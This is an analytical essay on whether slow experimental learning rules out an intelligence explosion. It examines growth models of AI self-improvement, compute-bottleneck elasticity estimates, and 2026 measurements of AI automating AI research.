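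The A-Lab supports the same conclusion, since its experiments were quick but its results were hard to judge. Although finding a protein's shape by experiment is slow, AlphaFold transformed the field because enough experimental results had already accumulated. Premise 3 therefore needs the qualification that slow experiments hold AI back only when earlier results don't already imply the answer.

The original argument is strongest for drugs. Psoriasis and lung fibrosis take as long to respond to a molecule designed by a computer as to one designed by a chemist, and checking software doesn't change that. Slow trials are also largely why the data are poor and checking is hard. If each trial took an afternoon, drug companies would soon have millions of results to train models on.

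AI companies' priorities may have exaggerated the contrast between mathematics and biology. The companies have put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can grade the answers, and less into problems where each attempt costs millions of dollars. More effort on biology might narrow the gap even if experiments got no faster.

The comparison also puts drugs at a disadvantage because trial results arrive years after AI chooses a drug. The mathematics of October 2026 came from a model that had existed for a few weeks. Rentosertib came from software that Insilico was using before it announced the molecule in February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. Today's trial results therefore measure how good AI was at biology around 2020. Even if the models of 2026 are far better at choosing drugs, few of the drugs they choose will finish phase 2 before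 about 2030.

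## What slow learning implies for the growth equations

The first four premises are about how people and machines learn, while the conclusion is about how fast AI capability grows. Premise 5, that an intelligence explosion requires learning to speed up as intelligence grows, connects them. Economists and computer scientists have written versions of this connection as equations, which make it possible to check whether the conclusion follows.

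### The exponent r

Let A be the capability of AI systems, or their efficiency, meaning how much work they get out of a given computer. The simplest model of self-improvement makes the pace of progress depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. If r is 0, A has no effect on the rate and growth is linear. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

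In this model each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Mathematical singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | None |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | None |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | None |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | After 3.4 years |
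| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | After 2 years |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anybody working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers think a curve with r above 1 might fit well over a large range of capabilities until some limit takes over, much as exponential growth describes a colony of bacteria before it runs out of food.

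### Jones's model

The value of r depends on how research works. Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured falling research productivity, had proposed a model of this in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In his version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68%. The exponent β, above 0, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology takes 41% more research output than the last.

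With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β. This is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The growth rate can hold steady only if the number of researchers grows exponentially. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, technology grows by about 3% a year when the research workforce grows by 2% a year. The model therefore reproduces premise 2 and the weaker form of premise 1, in which knowledge grows by a constant percentage while research effort multiplies.

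Now suppose that AI systems do the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the amount of computing available, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, everything in front of the last A is constant, so r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

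With the same numbers as before, r rises from 0.5 to 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency still takes 41% more research output than the last, but it also supplies 68% more, so it takes only 84% as long and progress accelerates. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.75, r would be 0.75 and each doubling would take 19% longer than the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't determine which one we are in from premise 2 alone. The critic needs the stronger claim that ideas get harder to find faster than AI can supply extra research.

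The case with fixed computing is sometimes called a "software-only singularity", a term that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces to Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth. Some papers, including that one, define r as λ ÷ β instead. The threshold is 1 under either definition, but the values of r can differ. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r is 1.25 under the definition used here and 1.5 under theirs.

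### Can more copies replace better researchers?

Assuming that L = CA brings the explosion back, but this assumption is open to doubt. Ord points out that if A is efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, in which AI systems become more numerous without becoming more intelligent.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that adding up researchers absurdly implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

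Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, people must do the rest, and research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. People can now spend all their time on the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of it, so research goes at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers are running. Tadepalli lets extra work on one task partly make up for too little work on another, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it. In his model, an explosion requires efficiency to rise fast enough and the share of human-only tasks to shrink fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. But progress can explode even if the human share only approaches zero and AI never takes over the last task.

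A related dispute is whether adding identical copies of an AI keeps adding to research. In *rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini presents a paper with Davidson that assumes, by default, that AI research labour rises in proportion to effective computing. One commenter objected that every new human colleague brings different training and ideas, whereas each AI is a clone. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary engineer, Ava, could retrain and think of new things, while a company that kept hiring ordinary engineers would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter granted that a few Avas would be worth having but thought a firm staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory".

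The equation can include diminishing returns to copying. If labour grows as (CA)^γ, with γ below 1, then r becomes 1 + γλ − β. In the example with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, an explosion occurs only if γ is above two-thirds, so diminishing returns would have to be fairly severe to prevent one.

### Felten's logarithm

Ed Felten gets a much slower result by assuming that progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

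dA/dt = k log A

A number's logarithm rises by the same amount each time the number is multiplied by a given factor. Under this equation, a machine with an intelligence of a million would therefore make progress only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. After a long time T, intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than linearly. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, it rises about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for linear growth.

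Felten bases the logarithmic relationship on computer chess, where ratings rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially. In his post for Princeton CITP, he admits that "we can't know for sure" whether designing machines follows the same pattern. But he finds it very plausible, having studied complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He thinks people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

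The graph shows how well people turned faster computers into stronger chess play. Because the chess programs weren't designing their successors, this is weak evidence about how much a more intelligent designer would speed up design.

The same equation can describe an AI that is barely accelerating or one that is growing faster than any exponential, again depending on the scale used to measure intelligence. If Felten's A is a logarithmic score, like a chess rating, we can convert it to the equivalent of odds by calculating e^A, where e is about 2.718. When A grows like T log T, it barely accelerates, but e^A grows like T^T, which goes 1, 4, 27, 256, 3,125 and is super-exponential.

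Felten also leaves out the number of designers. Ord considers a case in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. The total is then

dA/dt = kA log A,

and growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. There is no singularity, but the growth is extremely fast. Ord notes that Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. It differs from Felten's only by the extra A. Felten's slow growth therefore depends on assuming that a gain in intelligence brings no matching increase in the number of designers at work.

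### Chollet's shrinking discoveries

Chollet's self-improving AI works faster after each discovery, but each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the first is worth K and each later one is worth 80% of its predecessor, the total is

K (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ...) = 5K.

An AI that made infinitely many discoveries in one afternoon would still end up with no more than 5K. This limit comes from the fixed fraction Chollet chose for his model, and it doesn't depend on the speed of the experiments or the AI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), makes the general point that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still have a limit on its total gain.

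In Chollet's simulation of science, the value of each discovery was not a fixed fraction of the one before, and a slower decline can remove the ceiling. If the first discovery is worth K, the second K/2, the third K/3 and so on, the total passes 5K at the 83rd discovery and 10K at the 12,367th, and it grows without limit. Under this rule, Chollet's AI would improve ever more slowly, but it would neither explode nor stagnate at a fixed level.

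He concedes in *The Singularity is not coming* that his result is about the long run, and that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries are available. This is a large concession, because a ceiling matters less the higher it is. Ord lists several things that could stop an explosion, including a shortage of training data and the limits of silicon chips and of neural networks as a method. AI capability could rise a thousandfold before levelling off at any of these.

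### Thorstad on the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2022) argues that sustained, accelerating growth that leaves AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is an extraordinary claim, and that its best-known defenders have given very little evidence for it. He doesn't propose a growth equation of his own. He called the growth assumptions implausible in his working paper but undersupported in the version published in *Philosophical Studies*. The
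 second charge is milder and fits his arguments better.

The philosopher David Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports this by comparing an average person with Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the assumption to hold over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

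The other target is Nick Bostrom, who writes the rate of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into design and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom supposes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Dividing one by the other gives I², so r is 2, and in his example intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He justifies the falling recalcitrance by supposing that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law.

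Thorstad correctly points out that effort was not constant, since the research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold. In Jones's model, an 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means that β is only about a fifth of λ. If AI supplied all the research effort, r would be about 1 + 0.8λ, which is 1.8 when λ is 1 and above 1 for every possible λ. Accounting for this growth therefore delays Bostrom's singularity but does not prevent it. The assumption that AI could supply all the effort is more doubtful, because chip research also needs factories and equipment.

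Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

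This argument also depends on the scale, as the chess ratings show. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has risen exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after he wrote, is an obvious candidate, though an imperfect one. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures, which would be infinite for a machine that never failed. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR sets, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

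In May 2024 Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, commented on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. He objected that standard economic models predict accelerating growth despite strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and output can pay for more AI. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive ("of course they aren't"). He said anyone can overcome them by assuming stronger growth elsewhere, and he asked for evidence that the stronger assumption is true. In terms of Jones's model, Sevilla argued that λ might exceed β, and Thorstad that nobody had shown that it does. Both can be right, but a paper that leaves r unknown gives only a reason to doubt an explosion, whereas the slow-learning argument is meant to show that there won't be one.

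Other commenters disputed Thorstad's claim that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement. The claim in effect applies Amdahl's law to the parts of an algorithm. One reply was that AI developers who run short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more. That works only when one input can replace another.

Some defenders have settled for a weaker hypothesis. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a less extreme period of rapid progress would be nearly as worrying for safety, and that the case for one is much easier to defend. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but treats rapid, dangerous gains as credible.

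### Ord's theorem

In all these equations, any gain in capability immediately starts to produce further gains. But real AI development goes in rounds, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord published his paper in August 2026 to show how much this delay matters. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

Let T₁ be the length of the first round, T₂ the length of the second, and so on, and let Aₙ be the capability after n rounds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if,

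1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... has a finite total, and
2. Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the lengths have a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish by some finite date, and capability goes to infinity by then unless the gains also have a finite total, as they do for Chollet's AI.

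Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. The rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite. A singularity then occurs after about 101 years, even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

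Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described a schedule in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose researchers that are themselves AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later worked out how quickly the machines have to improve for a singularity to occur. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, there is no singularity, but if it is n² times as fast, there is.

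Now compare Solomonoff's schedule with one in which every round takes six months and raises capability from A to A + A²:

| Round | Solomonoff: time elapsed | Solomonoff: speed | Fixed rounds: time elapsed | Fixed rounds: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 | 1 year | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 8 | 1.5 years | 42 |
| 4 | 3.75 years | 16 | 2 years | 1,806 |
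| 5 | 3.875 years | 32 | 2.5 years | 3,263,442 |

Of the two, only Solomonoff's schedule has a singularity, which comes at four years. But after two and a half years, the fixed rounds have multiplied capability more than three million times, while Solomonoff's computers are only twice as fast as at the start. His schedule catches up only in the last billionth of a billionth of a second before the four years end.

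The continuous equation reaches infinity after the first six months if it has the same feedback, an increase of A² per six months. The stepped version has reached 2 by then. The difference arises entirely because gains in the continuous equation compound at every instant instead of twice a year.

Nobody has shown that AI could improve by A² in a round, and in the last row it would have to become 1,807 times as capable in six months. Growth can also accelerate more mildly, as in Ord's example of a measure of intelligence that rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, an ever-rising growth rate leads to a singularity. Ord shows that such growth could instead keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, and he thinks this is more likely because generation times probably can't shrink to zero. Rewriting the software around a model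 can take seconds, but designing better training takes months and replacing a chip-making technology takes decades.

He considers it quite plausible that each round would improve AI by about the same percentage. Growth would then accelerate while the rounds kept getting shorter, settle into a faster exponential once they couldn't get any shorter, and then level off near some limit.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a compatible result with a different model. He divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the extra difficulty of the next improvement, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, as in an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones later, and if it is below 1, the effects fade. With a fixed delay of τ between an improvement and its return in a better system, the effects can grow at a rate of at most

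ln R ÷ τ,

where R is the reproduction number. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effects double every six months at most, however many researchers or computers a company adds. But Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where doubling an advantage means squaring it in ordinary terms. A system that was 10% more capable than it would otherwise have been would be 21% more capable after six months, then 46%, then 114%. The delay limits the speed of the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

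### What would rule out both

No experiment gets any faster in Ord's fixed rounds. Each takes six months, from the first to the last, and capability explodes because each round achieves more than the one before. This exposes an ambiguity in premise 5. An explosion does require learning to speed up if that means more progress per year. It doesn't require each experiment to take less time, which is the only kind of speeding up that premise 3 rules out. The slow-learning argument therefore needs a further premise about how much a single round can achieve:

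| What each six-month round does | A after 2.5 years | A after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Adds 5% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Doubles A | 32 | 1,024 |
| Adds A² | 3,263,442 | A number with 209 digits |

Limiting each round's gain to a constant percentage would rule out super-exponential growth, but the third row shows that the percentage must also be small to rule out an explosion. AI that doubled in capability every six months would be growing exponentially, but it would improve a thousandfold in five years, which most people would call an explosion. Similarly, Ord warns that if AI made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

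Critics could defend a small limit in three ways. They could argue that β exceeds λ, so that improvements get harder faster than AI can supply research. This argument would work even if every experiment were instant. They could argue for a low ceiling, as Chollet does, though they would need evidence of where it is. Or they could argue that the number of experiments in a round is limited. If a laboratory can run only a thousand experiments at a time and each yields limited information, even a perfect reasoner can learn only a limited amount per round.

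That last argument makes the best use of premises 3 and 4, but it also has to show that small amounts of knowledge never bring very large gains. Otherwise, a limit on information is not a limit on capability. A single bit of information can tell a designer which of two methods works better, and the better method might be 1% more efficient or twice as efficient.

Past growth rates can't settle which of these limits holds. Ord shows that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole course of the feedback, so measurements over a limited period are only partial evidence. Thorstad uses the same reasoning against Chalmers's example of Turing, but it also applies to the critics' long record of slowing research productivity, which comes from a period when discoveries did not directly produce more researchers.

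A limit on the number of experiments is plausible when each one needs a patient, a mouse or a field of wheat, because a more intelligent AI doesn't create more of these. The limit is less plausible when the experiments are computer programs, since more efficient software could let the same machines run more of them in every round.

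## AI research, where the experiments run on computers

AI research is the strongest challenge to the view that learning is slow. To test a new training method, researchers change a program, train a neural network with it and measure the result. They don't have to grow cells, recruit patients or build a collider. If such experiments are quick and cheap enough, slow learning in other fields would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

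AI research is still empirical, though. Researchers cannot predict from theory how well a new design will perform, so they have to train and test each one, which takes time and computing power.

### What an AI experiment takes

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a leading model can take three months or more. More than 20 people signed the paper in September, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It argues that an explosion is a serious possibility, but that long training runs might help slow it down.

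People can choose how long a training run lasts, unlike a cell culture. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train the same model in six weeks instead of three months, or spend three months on a model that would previously have taken six months. Shorter runs allow faster rounds of improvement, but with a smaller gain in each. The company can also keep improving a finished model with further training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. This matters because, as Ord showed, growth cannot reach a mathematical singularity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

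Most AI experiments are much smaller than a full training run. Researchers try an idea on a small model and hope the result will hold for a large one. Often it does, and the scaling laws for language models came from fitting curves to many smaller runs. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains when they use little. Researchers who had tested it only on tiny models might have dropped it.

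Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and recommend a method that helps small models but hurts large ones. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of training a small model by 20%, but the saving shrinks by 8 percentage points each time the model becomes ten times larger. For a model a thousand times larger, the method would raise the cost by 4%. A researcher who tested only the small model would recommend the method. Testing a model ten times larger as well would show the saving fall to 12%, and the researcher might then predict the higher cost for the largest model, provided that the trend continued.

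Computing is also scarce, because a chip running an experiment can't train the next flagship model or serve customers at the same time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and computing came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Companies can buy more chips, but making them and building data centres to hold them takes years. The dispute over a software-only explosion is therefore about what a company could do with roughly the computing it already has.

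### What happens if only research labour grows

Suppose AI gives a laboratory a thousand times as much research labour but no more computing for experiments. Whether its research then goes a thousand times faster or only twice as fast depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 2 means that if computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the laboratory will use about 2% more computing per researcher. An elasticity of 0 means the laboratory will keep the same ratio whatever the prices, because more of either input is useless without more of the other.

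Economists often describe this with the formula

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is research output, K is computing and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The number ρ determines the elasticity, σ, because σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1.

If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero for both values of ρ. At ρ = −1, where L^ρ is 1/L, output approaches 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, so it can at most double. At ρ = −0.1, output approaches 1 ÷ 0.5^10, which is 1,024.

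| Research labour (L) | Output at ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | Output at ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | Output at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | Output at ρ = 0.61 (σ = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 109 | 1,000 | About 320,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1,024 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

(At ρ = 0 the formula turns into the square root of K × L.)

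Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on research output. This does not rule out an explosion, because the ceiling can be very high. At ρ = −0.1, labour would have to grow about 280 billion-fold for output to get even halfway to the limit of 1,024, and until then research behaves much as it would with no limit.

The row for a thousandfold increase is roughly the relevant one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. They assume that AI systems reach expert level without needing more computing to run than today's systems. They also assign all the company's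 computing to running the AI researchers, which would leave none for the experiments.

With a thousand times the labour, research output would double at ρ = −1 and rise almost 18-fold at ρ = −0.1. If progress rose in proportion, a doubling would not be an explosion, but the larger increase would fit more than a decade of progress into a year for as long as it lasted. Critics who argue that computing limits AI research therefore also need to specify how tight the limit is.

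### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They compared research computing per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. If companies buy much more computing per employee when it gets relatively cheaper, computing and employees can probably replace each other.

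Measured this way, the elasticity σ was 2.58. At that value, when the relative price of computing halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee, and more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing. As the best models grow, testing an idea at close to full size takes more computing. They therefore divided the computing used for research by the computing used to train large models, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity, σ, fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

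The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. Suppose the price of computing halves while the amount needed for the latest model grows eightfold. A full-size experiment then costs four times as much. If the company spends a growing share of its budget on computing, in the first calculation it seems to be replacing staff with computing as computing gets cheaper. In the second, it seems to be paying more for something that staff can't replace.

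The right calculation depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the best models. If they must, more efficient software doesn't relieve the shortage. A company that makes training twice as efficient can train a model effectively twice as big, and experiments close to that size take as much hardware as before. Better extrapolation from small experiments would relieve the shortage. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand of them on the hardware needed for one full-size test. AI systems that learned to extrapolate from smaller models than human researchers can would be replacing observation with better thinking, and premise 4 is that this can't be done to any great extent.

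The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they took research computing to be a third of training computing at every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate uses better data, but adjusting for the size of the latest models changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure.

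In Whitfill and Wu's version of Jones's equation, a lasting software-only explosion is possible with σ above 1 as long as the difficulty of finding improvements doesn't grow faster than AI's supply of research labour. With σ below 1, it requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves. However, this requirement is for acceleration that never fades, and the 18-fold rise in the table would be less than that.

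### Estimates of r

If computing power is not the limit, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1, where r = λ ÷ β is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Tadepalli collects estimates of r from several overlapping teams: Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Ege Erdil and colleagues.

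| Team | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and the highest is for language models, the most relevant field. But three of the five ranges include values well below 1.

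Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They calculate that, with these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI does all the research, that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

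A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. In Jones's model λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, progress doesn't accelerate at all. Changing λ alone is probably too harsh a correction, because historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either number alone. Keeping the ratio and setting λ to 1 lowers β to about 0.72, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. The model still forecasts acceleration after this correction, but the forecast depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

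The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when computing grew rapidly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have been possible only with more computing. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also give reasons why r might be higher. For example, the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

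### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model requires both growing efficiency and a growing share of research tasks that AI can do. His paper, dated 27 October 2026, estimates a separate r for each.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so he infers the share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and no longer ones. If we know how research hours divide between short and long tasks, the horizon gives the share of the work that AI can do. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half of all the work, for example, one doubling would leave them with 20% of it and a second with 8%.

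After excluding the part of this trend that came from extra computing, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45 for the share of tasks, well above the threshold of 1. For efficiency he gets only 1.07. AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, but research staff at leading companies have grown almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of research has produced barely more than one doubling of efficiency.

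Both figures are uncertain, so he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this percentage depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its r was lower in 80% of the draws.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. The forecast by Chan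 and colleagues starts from a doubling every 4.5 months. Over three years, software would become 16 times as efficient at the slower rate and 256 times as efficient at the faster one.

Tadepalli models only whether AI can replace human thinking. He leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so we can't tell from his result whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process first. His time horizons also come from software and research tasks with a clear end, which plenty of research lacks.

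### Faster work and faster progress

In 2026, AI companies published several measurements of how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the trend points towards a system that could design its own successor, but adds, "We are not there yet".

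The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster a team works. If a team used to write 100 lines a day, and now still writes 100 while AI adds 400, AI writes 80% of the code without reducing the team's work. The extra code may be valuable, or it may be code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

The 26% figure is more informative. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and people moved to the remaining 74%, the same staff would get through about 35% more, a substantial gain but far from an explosion. The gain could be larger if AI did far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. Outsiders can't tell whether this is so, because Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings.

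More work also doesn't bring proportionally more progress. A team that writes code five times as fast can test five times as many ideas only if it has the computing power to run the tests. Otherwise it has to choose its experiments better or wait for a free chip to run the finished code. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu report. It would take 69 improvements of that size to halve the training time.

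People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on staff surveys.

Cunningham and colleagues try to connect these measurements to the pace of progress. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if the number of researchers, the amount of computing and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. More efficient software has a direct effect on later progress, usually slowing it because the remaining problems are harder. It also has an indirect effect, because it makes AI more capable and therefore more useful in research. They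 multiply the strengths of the steps in the indirect effect, then add the direct effect. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1.

Suppose that the direct effect is 0.4, that 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If better AI became more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability sped up research by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. This change could happen without any single breakthrough and without AI taking over every research task.

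From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Because these gains compound, a ten-point improvement in AI would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with four times at 15%. AI could therefore more than double the productivity of a company's researchers while the gain per point remained below the 15% threshold.

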